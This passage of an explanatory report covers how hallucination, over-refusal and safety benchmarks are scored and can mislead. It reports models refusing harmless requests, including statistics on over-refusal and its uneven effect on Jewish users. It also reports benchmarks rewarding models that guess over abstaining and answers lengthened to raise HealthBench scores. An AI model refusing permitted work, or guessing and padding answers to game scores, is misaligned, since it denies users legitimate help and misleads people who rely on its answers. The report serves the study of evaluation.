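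The ranking of real models can also depend on the denominator. In the FACTS Parametric results, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of questions correctly and abstained on 1.4%, while GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and abstained on 67.6%. Gemini was therefore wrong on about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 mini on about 16%. As a share of attempted questions, wrong answers made up 22% for Gemini and 50% for GPT-5 mini. As a share of questions not answered correctly, including abstentions, they made up 94% for Gemini and 20% for GPT-5 mini.

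Each rate is useful for a different purpose. The share of all questions answered falsely estimates how many false answers a user will get from 100 questions, while the share of attempts that are false estimates the chance that a given answer is wrong. The AA-Omniscience rate shows how a model behaves when it can't give the right answer, which matters to a developer who wants it to look things up or pass the question to a person. It is a poor guide to how often users see a false answer, since a model with 99 right answers and one wrong one would have a rate of 100%.

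The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article from deeplearning.ai, wrongly describes it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. The article reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which would add up to 142% of the answers under that description. With the correct definition, the model was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, which is consistent with the article's net score of 13, allowing for rounding.

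Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at its highest setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four points. The improvement is large, but a 51% hallucination rate doesn't mean that half of Astra's answers were false.

Claude Fable 5.2's leading scores on version 1.1 show how much a hallucination score can depend on its denominator. The model's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly. Those errors make up 12% or 13% of its attempts, but roughly 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

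Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis' current list, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. A small model can get a low rate by abstaining on most questions. A model that gets five questions in a hundred right, gets seven wrong and abstains on the other 88 has a rate of 7%. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the net score but note that every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall index of model intelligence, and gives accuracy twice the weight.

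### Search, difficulty and length

Access to search can change a hallucination rate more than switching models does. On HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5's rate was about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. The initial questions were the same, so the difference is reasonably direct evidence of the effect of search.

Scores from different tests are harder to compare. GPT-5 mini was right on 16.0% of questions in FACTS Parametric, where it had no tools, and on 67.9% in FACTS Search, where it had a search engine. But Cheng and colleagues chose the two sets of questions in different ways, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of search. In FACTS Search, they gave every model the same engine, Brave Search, because a better engine would improve a model's score.

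The difficulty of the questions matters because benchmark designers usually choose ones that models get wrong. For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues started with questions that reflect what many users want to know, then favored less common topics. They kept only questions that none of five open models had answered correctly, and had three people verify each one. This filter keeps the test useful as models improve, but removes most of the easy questions that make up everyday use, so Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy of 30.5% doesn't mean it would be wrong about most things people ask.

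Removing easy questions affects the three rates differently. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong, and abstains on 200. The designers then remove 400 of the questions it got right.

| | Original 1,000 questions | Remaining 600 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 20% | 33% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 25% | 50% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 50% |
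| Net score | 40 | 0 |

AA-Omniscience also changed in October 2026, when version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models' net scores fell, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the change in questions rather than to worse models. The hallucination rate has the advantage of being more stable, because its unusual denominator leaves out questions that a model gets right. It can still change if models are more or less willing to guess on the new questions.

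Longer answers are more likely to fail when a single error fails the whole answer. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing an error, and one with 30 claims has a 79% chance. A test such as FACTS Grounding, which rejects a response for one unsupported claim, will therefore tend to favor models that write less, although its rule against evasive answers limits this advantage. FACTS Multimodal, which asks questions about images, is similarly strict. One model's description of a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it also said that the artist's signature was white when it was black.

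OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the time of GPT-5, gives rates per claim and per response for the same models.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

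GPT-4o has a slightly higher rate of incorrect claims than o3, but o3 has a slightly higher rate of responses with a major error. Both differences are small, and o3's longer answers may partly explain why the two measures rank the models differently. o3 makes about nine claims per response, and 12.7% of its claims are incorrect. If errors were independent, roughly 70% of its responses would contain at least one. The reported 22.0% is much lower because it covers only major errors, and probably also because errors tend to occur in the same responses.

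Counting claims removes this penalty on long answers, but it rewards a model that makes only a few safe statements. Wei and colleagues therefore combined the share of supported claims with a second measure, the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. They took the harmonic mean of the two, as in the F1 score for short questions. With K set at 64, an answer with five claims, all supported, scores 0.14, while an answer with 60 supported claims and ten unsupported ones scores 0.90. K reflects how much detail the evaluator wants, so a low K suits a customer who prefers short answers.

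### One model on four tests

Claude Opus 4.5 was among the newest models in the FACTS results of December 2025. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but few models have comparable results on so many kinds of test. These failure rates are calculated from the scores Cheng and colleagues published.

| Test | What the model works from | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
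| FACTS Search | Web search | A wrong answer, as a share of attempts | 11.8% |
| FACTS Grounding | A supplied document | A response with an unsupported claim, or one that evades the request | 37.9% |
| FACTS Multimodal | An image and its own knowledge | A response that contradicts the image or known facts | 48.9% |
| FACTS Parametric | Its own knowledge | A wrong answer, as a share of attempts | 64.5% |

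Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate would be about 80% on FACTS Parametric with the AA-Omniscience denominator, and about 10% on FACTS Search with all questions as the denominator. A salesperson could therefore report 10% and a critic 80%, both correctly calculated from the same paper.

Cheng and colleagues also average a model's accuracy on the four tests into a single FACTS Score. Claude Opus 4.5 has a FACTS Score of 51.3, but none of its four results is within ten points of that average. The researchers recommend looking at the tests separately. A company that wants summaries of its own documents, for example, would learn most from FACTS Grounding. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest FACTS Score, but it scored 69.0 on FACTS Grounding, below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro at 74.2.

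## Does a low hallucination score mean that a model's answers can be relied on?

Every hallucination score depends on a grader, and most graders are now programs. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of grader on four datasets, using 37 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Some graders count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, and others compare meanings numerically. Q² turns the answer into questions and checks whether answering them from the source text produces the same replies. Critic is a classifier trained on labeled conversations. The last two kinds were GPT-4 acting as a judge and a combination of several graders.

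Two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, came with labels showing which responses contain hallucinations. The table shows how closely each grader agreed with those labels on five parts of the data. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and guessing would score about 0.5.

| Grader | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Several graders combined | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
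| Q² | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Critic | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of meaning to the source | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Trained consistency checker | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the researchers measured agreement differently for graders that give a yes-or-no verdict and graders that give a number. The range within each row matters more. Critic did well on all three parts of Begin, which resembles its training data, but no better than chance on HaluEval, even on conversations. GPT-4 was the only grader that did reasonably well everywhere.

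Agreement between the graders was also poor, and some of it was misleading. On two parts of Begin, the consistency checker and the similarity measure flagged every response as a hallucination. Because most responses there did contain one, these two graders' results often matched those of the better graders, even though they didn't separate good responses from bad.

A model's score may also depend on how the grader treats refusals to answer. Kulkarni and colleagues found that Google's early Gemma models often declined to answer. The similarity measure lowered their scores for this, while Critic and GPT-4 raised them. Two hallucination scores could therefore have led a buyer to opposite conclusions about the same models. These models and judges are old, and newer judges may well be better. But a good result on one kind of text is still weak evidence that a grader works on another.

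### Grading by shared words

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examines ROUGE, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries. Many researchers use it to decide which answers are wrong when they test hallucination detectors, programs that estimate whether an answer is false. ROUGE-L, the usual version, finds the longest series of words that the answer and the answer key share in the same order. It then takes the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer's words and the fraction of the key's words that belong to this series. Researchers often count any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination.

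Suppose the answer key is "Canberra" and a model replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Only one of the reply's six words matches the single word in the key, so the score is 0.29 and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the key is "14 March 1879" and the model replies "14 March 1897", two of the three words match, so the score is 0.67 and the wrong answer does not count as a hallucination.

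In a study by Janiak and colleagues, three people checked 200 answers that Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave to real Google queries. They agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels, compared with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. Both graders caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. The 40% figure is probably too low for ordinary answers, because the sample deliberately included many on which the two graders disagreed. Across three complete datasets, GPT-4o-mini agreed with 63% of ROUGE's hallucination labels for Mistral and 73% for Llama 3.1 8B.

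A faulty grader also distorts measurements of how well hallucination detectors work. The usual measure, as for semantic entropy, is how often a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. On Mistral's answers, a detector based on perplexity scored 85.2% with ROUGE as the grader, but 58.4% with GPT-4o-mini. Janiak and colleagues report this as a fall of 45.9% because they divide the difference by the lower score, but the fall is 31% of the original score.

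That was the worst case. Semantic entropy's score fell from 83.6% to 72.9% on the same questions, and on Llama's answers, three of the six detectors did slightly better on average with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Giving the models a few sample answers in the expected format also narrowed the gap, which suggests that ROUGE scores had partly reflected format.

ROUGE gives long answers lower scores whether or not they are true, so a detector that responds to length looks good when ROUGE is the grader. The output of Eigenscore, a detector that analyzes a model's internal activity, had a correlation of 0.89 with the length of Mistral's answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the average length of several Mistral answers, used alone as a detector, scored 71.3%, ahead of Eigenscore at 69.4% and close to semantic entropy at 73.2%. Wrong answers tended to be longer, so length is a useful clue, but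 it doesn't help detect short, confident falsehoods.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found similar problems in a larger study of 22 detection methods and 12 open models. A simple text comparison, with no access to the model's internal activity, scored almost perfectly on widely used benchmarks. The true and false answers in those benchmarks must therefore differ in ways that have little to do with truth. Once the researchers controlled for this, most established detectors did about as well as guessing. Only two detectors consistently did better, both trained on labeled examples of a model's internal activity, and the researchers had developed one of them.

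*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, in its mathematical setting, hallucinations can be detected reliably if the detector learns from both correct statements and statements that someone has labeled as wrong. If the detector learns only from correct statements, the task is as hard as a classic problem in learning theory that is known to be very difficult.

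### Errors in the answer key

People make mistakes when they label hallucinations, especially in long documents. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* while building TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 answers to questions about supplied texts of up to 94,000 characters. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore collected up to six labels for each sentence and used the majority label.

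No detector did very well. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a plain instruction to judge each answer, caught 82% of the answers with hallucinations, but 40% of the answers it flagged had none. About 35% of all the answers contained a hallucination, so an evaluator who counted flagged answers would report a rate of about 48%. If the detector's error rates stayed the same, a model that hallucinated in only 5% of its answers would appear to do so in 32%.

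Detection was even less accurate on long texts. The judge's F1 score, here the harmonic mean of the share of hallucinations it caught and the share of its flags that were correct, fell from 0.71 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000. The score of a Mistral model that the researchers had trained as a detector fell from 0.73 to 0.50. The same kind of detector scored 0.996 on HaluEval, where a model had written the false answers on request. Errors written on request are evidently much easier to detect than the ones models make on their own.

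Teams that can't afford annotators often have a language model write the labels. When Chen and colleagues tried this, only 74.9% of the labels were right, yet one detector's F1 score rose from 0.69 with human labels to 0.93 with the model's. This detector used the labeling model's prompt with a few examples added, so it probably made many of the same mistakes, which would have been scored as correct.

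Random errors have the opposite effect. Flipping 15% of the human labels at random lowered the same detector's score to 0.61. An evaluator who knows only that the labels are 85% accurate therefore can't tell whether a detector's score is too high or too low.

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) avoids doubts about the answer key by testing models on facts about its author, a software researcher who isn't widely known. Monperrus asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked every statement. His results list 33 models, though his abstract counts 29. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no factual errors. Others gave him the wrong birth year, a doctorate from the wrong university or awards he never won.

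This answer key is unusually trustworthy, but it covers only one answer per model about one person. If the biography were a random sample, a model that made no errors in it could still make errors in up to 95% of biographies. Monperrus also counts errors without counting correct facts, which favors short answers. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest answer and made no errors, while the longest answer, about eight times as long, contained at least ten.

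Monperrus also tested whether language models could do the checking. He gave each model a list of the false statements he had already found and asked which ones appeared in a biography. Gemini 3 Pro found 88% of them with almost no false alarms, and GPT-4o-mini found 34%. Gemini 3 Pro had made four errors in its own biography of him, so its success as a judge probably depended heavily on the list. A user asking about a stranger would not have such a list, and a model working from one can't detect new falsehoods.

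### Questions and measures that don't suit the field

Even an accurate grader may measure the wrong thing for a particular profession. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, put 64 questions about voting rules and medical complaints to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a political consultant and a physician. An automatic evaluator then rated all the answers on 12 measures related to hallucination, including a total that combined several of the others.

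On politics, the consultant's total was lower than the model's, as one would hope (9.2 against 11.0, where a higher number means a greater risk of hallucination). On medicine, the physician's total was considerably higher than the model's, which, taken literally, would mean that the physician was more likely to be making things up.

The main reason was that his answers contained three times as many factual claims for their length (14.9 against 5.0 on the evaluator's scale). He also cited nothing, while the model's answers often referred to recognized conditions and treatments. When asked what source he would give, he said "med school". His answers also scored higher for speculative language (5.3 against 0.7), because doctors keep several diagnoses in mind until the test results arrive. The evaluator treats statements like "It's possible you have this, so let's run some tests" as a warning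 sign, even though they are good medical practice.

Norman and colleagues conclude that experts should take part from the start, before anyone writes the questions. The consultant had helped write the political questions, whereas the researchers had written the medical ones themselves from public material. Specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour, but Norman and colleagues argue that developers can reuse an expert's answers to test every new model until the law or the science changes.

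This is a small case study with one doctor and an old model, and four of the measures gave every answer a zero because they test for features of fiction. The study doesn't establish how many of the model's medical answers were correct or how often hallucination scores fail in this way, but it does show that a measure can give credit for the appearance of evidence. HalluHard, which tests long answers with citations, is better protected because its judge reads the cited source, but it would still fail a doctor who gave sound advice from memory.

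### When guessing pays

A score can also mislead because of how it treats questions that the model can't answer. Adam Kalai and three co-authors set out the problem in a 2025 paper from OpenAI, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published the argument in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

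The 2025 paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine of them grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates answers on a scale, but an admission of ignorance may still get a lower rating than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer and tell the model so in the question. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, then:

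expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
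| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 |

The penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models would each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and would get a quarter of the other 40 right by guessing. The first model abstains on those 40, so its accuracy is 60%. The second guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong, so its accuracy is 70%. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses three, the first model scores 60 and the second scores −20.

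Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that American college entrance exams once used. OpenAI's proposal is unusual because it would include the confidence threshold for answering in each question, and would do so in established benchmarks as well as special tests of hallucination. A single model could then adjust its caution to each threshold. When the threshold is hidden, no model can score best at every level of caution unless it is always right.

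The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses. Grading answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" doesn't account for the size of an error, so a date that is one day off counts as much as a tenfold error in a drug dose. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and a sensible writer would leave out the doubtful ones instead of abstaining altogether. The best penalty for an error also depends on the harm it would do, which differs between users. They accept that any particular threshold may be arbitrary but argue that stating it at least makes the grading fair.

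There is also a case for not penalizing guesses. A programmer who can run tests on a model's code loses little if the first attempt fails, so it makes sense to reward attempts. A user who can check an answer in seconds may prefer a guess with a 60% chance of being right to no answer at all. GPT-5 mini's 68% abstention rate on the FACTS questions would annoy many customers. These are good reasons to use a low threshold for some tasks, but they don't apply when the user can't check the answer.

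Some hallucination tests already discourage guessing. AA-Omniscience adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above 50%. The F1 score on SimpleQA Verified penalizes wrong answers less. It equals twice the number of right answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number of attempts, so a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For a model with an F1 of 55.6, that means any chance above about 28%.

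Accuracy alone would hide large differences between some models. Live in the Future gives AA-Omniscience results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both had an accuracy of about 57%. Their hallucination rates, measured as shares of the questions they didn't answer correctly, were 86% and 36%. This implies about 37 and 15.5 wrong answers per 100 questions. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, the models would score about 20 and 41.5. If each wrong answer lost three points, they would score about −54 and 10.5. Both models might have abstained more often if the questions had stated the higher penalty, which is a good reason to state it.

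### Calibration as a remedy

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is 80% confident in a group of answers but only 60% of them are right, it will answer when the threshold is 75% and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

Good calibration would also be useful outside tests, because users of the same model could each choose their own confidence threshold instead of needing the developer to set one. A hospital could accept only answers above 95% confidence and pass the rest to a person, while a quiz team could accept anything above 50%.

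OpenAI's researchers suggest a way to check a model's calibration from its behavior, without asking it to state a probability. An evaluator gives the model the same questions with different confidence thresholds, say 50%, 75% and 90%, and compares how often it answers and how often it is wrong. A well-calibrated model will abstain more as the threshold rises, and at least 90% of the answers it gives at the highest threshold should be right. The researchers leave open whether existing models would pass.

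A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate, and good average calibration can hide failures in one field. Suppose a model is 80% confident in every answer, but is right 95% of the time on geography and 65% on law. On a test with equal numbers of geography and law questions, it would look perfectly calibrated, but a lawyer using it would find errors in 35% of its answers instead of the expected 20%.

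Good calibration can even guarantee errors in base models. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, shows that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. For example, a base model with no information about a person's birthday is well calibrated if it gives each day of the year a probability of 1/365. If it then has to write a date, the date will almost certainly be wrong. According to this theory, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

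OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when they are uncertain, even though no model will ever answer every question correctly. In the birthday example, a guessed date has a 1/365 chance of being right, which is far below any sensible threshold for answering, so a finished model that acted on its own probabilities would abstain. Calibrated probabilities indicate when a model is uncertain, but post-training or the surrounding software still has to make the model act on them.

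### One try or sixteen

Many hallucination tests, including AA-Omniscience, ask each question once. People who rely on a model ask similar questions repeatedly, in different words, and need the answer to be right every time.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how this requirement affects a score. Their benchmark has 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with four questions that test the same skill with small changes in names, order or layout. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, without letting them use tools.

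If a model gets a question right c times out of six, its accuracy on a single try is c/6. The chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all right is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four of the c right answers. With one failure in six, accuracy is 83%, but the chance of four right answers is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying these chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 tries succeed.

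| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models average 85.8% when all 16 tries must be right. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try, but 29.4 points behind on 16. Part of that gap comes from Opus 5.5's refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures because the questions are harmless. Without the refusals, its result on 16 tries would be 67.4%.

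The score is bound to fall somewhat, since a single failure makes a whole family count as failed. If every try by GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of failing, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It actually does so 92.4% of the time because its failures are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model failed all six times, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

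Users need different precautions for these two kinds of failure. Asking a question several times and taking the most common answer helps if the model usually gets it right, but not if the model always gets it wrong.

Models that answered one version of a question correctly could also fail another. For each of the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model got exactly one of the four versions wrong at least once and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

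Wrong answers often came without a warning. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to check the failures for expressions of doubt or alternatives. It found them in 39% of the cases it examined from Anthropic's models, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second judge found lower rates for all three, in the same order. The researchers didn't label the correct answers, so Anthropic's models may hedge more often whether they are right or wrong.

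These percentages are not hallucination rates, because about 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading an image, and only about 8% came from accepting a false premise or answering a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so everyday questions of the same kind should be easier. On the 136 original questions, individual human testers were right 90.8% of the time, below the top models' accuracy on one try, but nobody measured how consistent the testers were.

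Two models with the same hallucination score can differ in how consistently they answer correctly. Suppose each gives false answers to 10% of questions on a single run. One is always wrong about the same ten questions in a hundred, while the other has a 10% chance of being wrong each time it answers any question. After five runs, the first model has answered 90 questions correctly every time, but the second has done so for only about 59. A company could identify the first model's ten bad questions and send them to a person. With the second model, an answer that was checked and found correct could be wrong the next time the question is asked, although semantic entropy would be more likely to flag that error than one the first model repeats every time.

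## Do the scores still mean the same once developers train towards them?

Developers see the same scores as buyers and use them to decide how to train a model and which version to release. A railway that pays bonuses for punctuality may get faster trains, or a timetable with six extra minutes on every route. Both raise the share of trains that arrive on time, but only faster trains get passengers home sooner. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) quotes its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

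### A simple model

Suppose that a model's score S is the sum of T, the property people care about, and E, everything else that affects the score. If T and E are independent, average zero and follow bell curves, then for a given score:

expected T = S × variance of T / (variance of T + variance of E)

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. If T and E both have a standard deviation of 1, the released version will score about 3.5 on average, but its T will be only about 1.8. With a cruder test, where E has a standard deviation of 2, the released version will have a higher score, about 5.6, but a lower T, about 1.1.

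This developer only chooses the model with the best score. Training towards the score can do more damage if E is easier to raise than T, as with the padded timetable. A hallucination test that gives no credit for abstaining encourages guessing as well as knowledge. A developer subject to a limit on loss could make the measured loss worse without weakening the model.

Longer answers can raise a score without being better. HealthBench grades answers to health questions against a list of points, and a longer answer has more chances to include them. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the raw score rose from 63.1 for GPT-5 to 64.2 for GPT-5.1, while the average answer grew from 2,904 to 4,222 characters. OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and with that adjustment the score fell from 57.7 to 50.9. The size of the drop depends on the size of the deduction,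 which is a judgment call because some of the extra text may have been useful.

### Refusing more

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. Safety training can push a model partway towards this. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that a developer who trains a model to reject more harmful requests may find that it also rejects harmless ones, such as "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to training examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. The model learns to refuse when it meets certain cues in the wording, and some of those cues also occur in harmless requests.

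Researchers measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with harmless requests that look risky. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) lists five such benchmarks (XSTest, OKTest, PHTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject) and criticizes them for mainly scoring each request separately. They can show how often a model refuses, but not whether a small change of wording would have changed its response.

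*UpSafe°C* (2025) compares a model before and after ordinary safety fine-tuning, and after the paper's own training method. All the requests were harmless.

| Requests refused | Original model | Safety fine-tuning | UpSafe°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench Hard-1K, fully | 26.2% | 39.9% | 30.1% |
| OR-Bench Hard-1K, fully or partly | 28.4% | 40.9% | 39.8% |
| MORBench, fully | 2.9% | 12.2% | 5.9% |
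| MORBench, fully or partly | 3.5% | 12.4% | 9.5% |

Fine-tuning made the model refuse far more harmless requests. The new method looks much better if only full refusals count, but on OR-Bench almost all of that advantage disappears when partial refusals are included. Whether partial refusals should count is debatable, because the median one on OR-Bench was 2,227 characters long, compared with 48 for a full refusal, and may have answered a harmless reading of the request.

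Some researchers combine both kinds of refusal in one score. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses an F1 score, in which refusing a harmful request counts as a hit and refusing a harmless one as a false alarm. On a test with 300 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, a model that refuses everything would get an F1 of 55%, while one that refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones would get 91%. In the paper's tests, models trained with one earlier method refused most harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones too, which an attack success rate alone would not have shown.

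*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 open models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. If making models safer always made them less helpful, the models that refused more harmless requests would have complied with fewer harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
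|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, so a high refusal rate does not prove that a model is safe. But with only 21 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off is still possible. The result is also compatible with the *UpSafe°C* experiment, which trained one model in different ways, because developers differ in skill and making a particular model more cautious may still reduce its helpfulness somewhat.

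Over-refusal also affects some people more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. When a user said they were proud to be Jewish, the older Llama-3-8B declined to say anything that might seem discriminatory.

Training can reduce over-refusal without making a model less safe. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits the refusals used in training into a stock refusal sentence and an explanation of why the request is harmful. A model trained only on the explanations refused fewer harmless requests and remained about as safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is more helpful on legitimate ones. OpenAI designed and ran both tests itself.

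OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones, but also get in the way of harmless users, who can retry with a less capable model. In November, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of two newer models after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Anyone who compares attack success rates before and after such a change also needs the over-refusal rates.

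### Improving because the model is more capable

A safety score can rise because a model is more capable overall. In 2024, Ren and colleagues tested how common this was. They combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the single scale that captured the most variation between models (about 71% for the 26 chat models). They then reversed safety scores where needed so that higher always meant safer, and compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the capability ranking.

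| Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Brier score, often used for calibration | 0.955 |
| ANLI, language questions chosen to fool older models | 0.815 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| Calibration error | 0.201 |
| Resistance to GCG attacks | −0.284 |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −0.314 |
| Resistance to TAP attacks | −0.428 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. TruthfulQA therefore ranked the models much as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues define safetywashing as presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety, and found that about half of the benchmarks they examined could be used this way.

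Calibration error and the Brier score both measure calibration, but the Brier formula also rewards capability. It averages the squared difference between a model's stated probability of being right and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one model is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error is zero, but the first has a Brier score of 0.0475 and the second 0.24 (lower is better), solely because the first is more accurate.

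Jailbreak resistance did not improve with capability and may have got slightly worse. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.31 could easily be due to chance, though −0.43 is less likely to be. As Ren and colleagues stress, a low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good, because a test that measured nothing would also have one.

A buyer may reasonably not care why a model repeats fewer misconceptions, since its answers are more correct even if the improvement comes from greater capability. The source matters more to someone judging a developer's safety work or the overall risk, because greater capability also brings dangers. In the same study, capability correlated strongly with knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.88.

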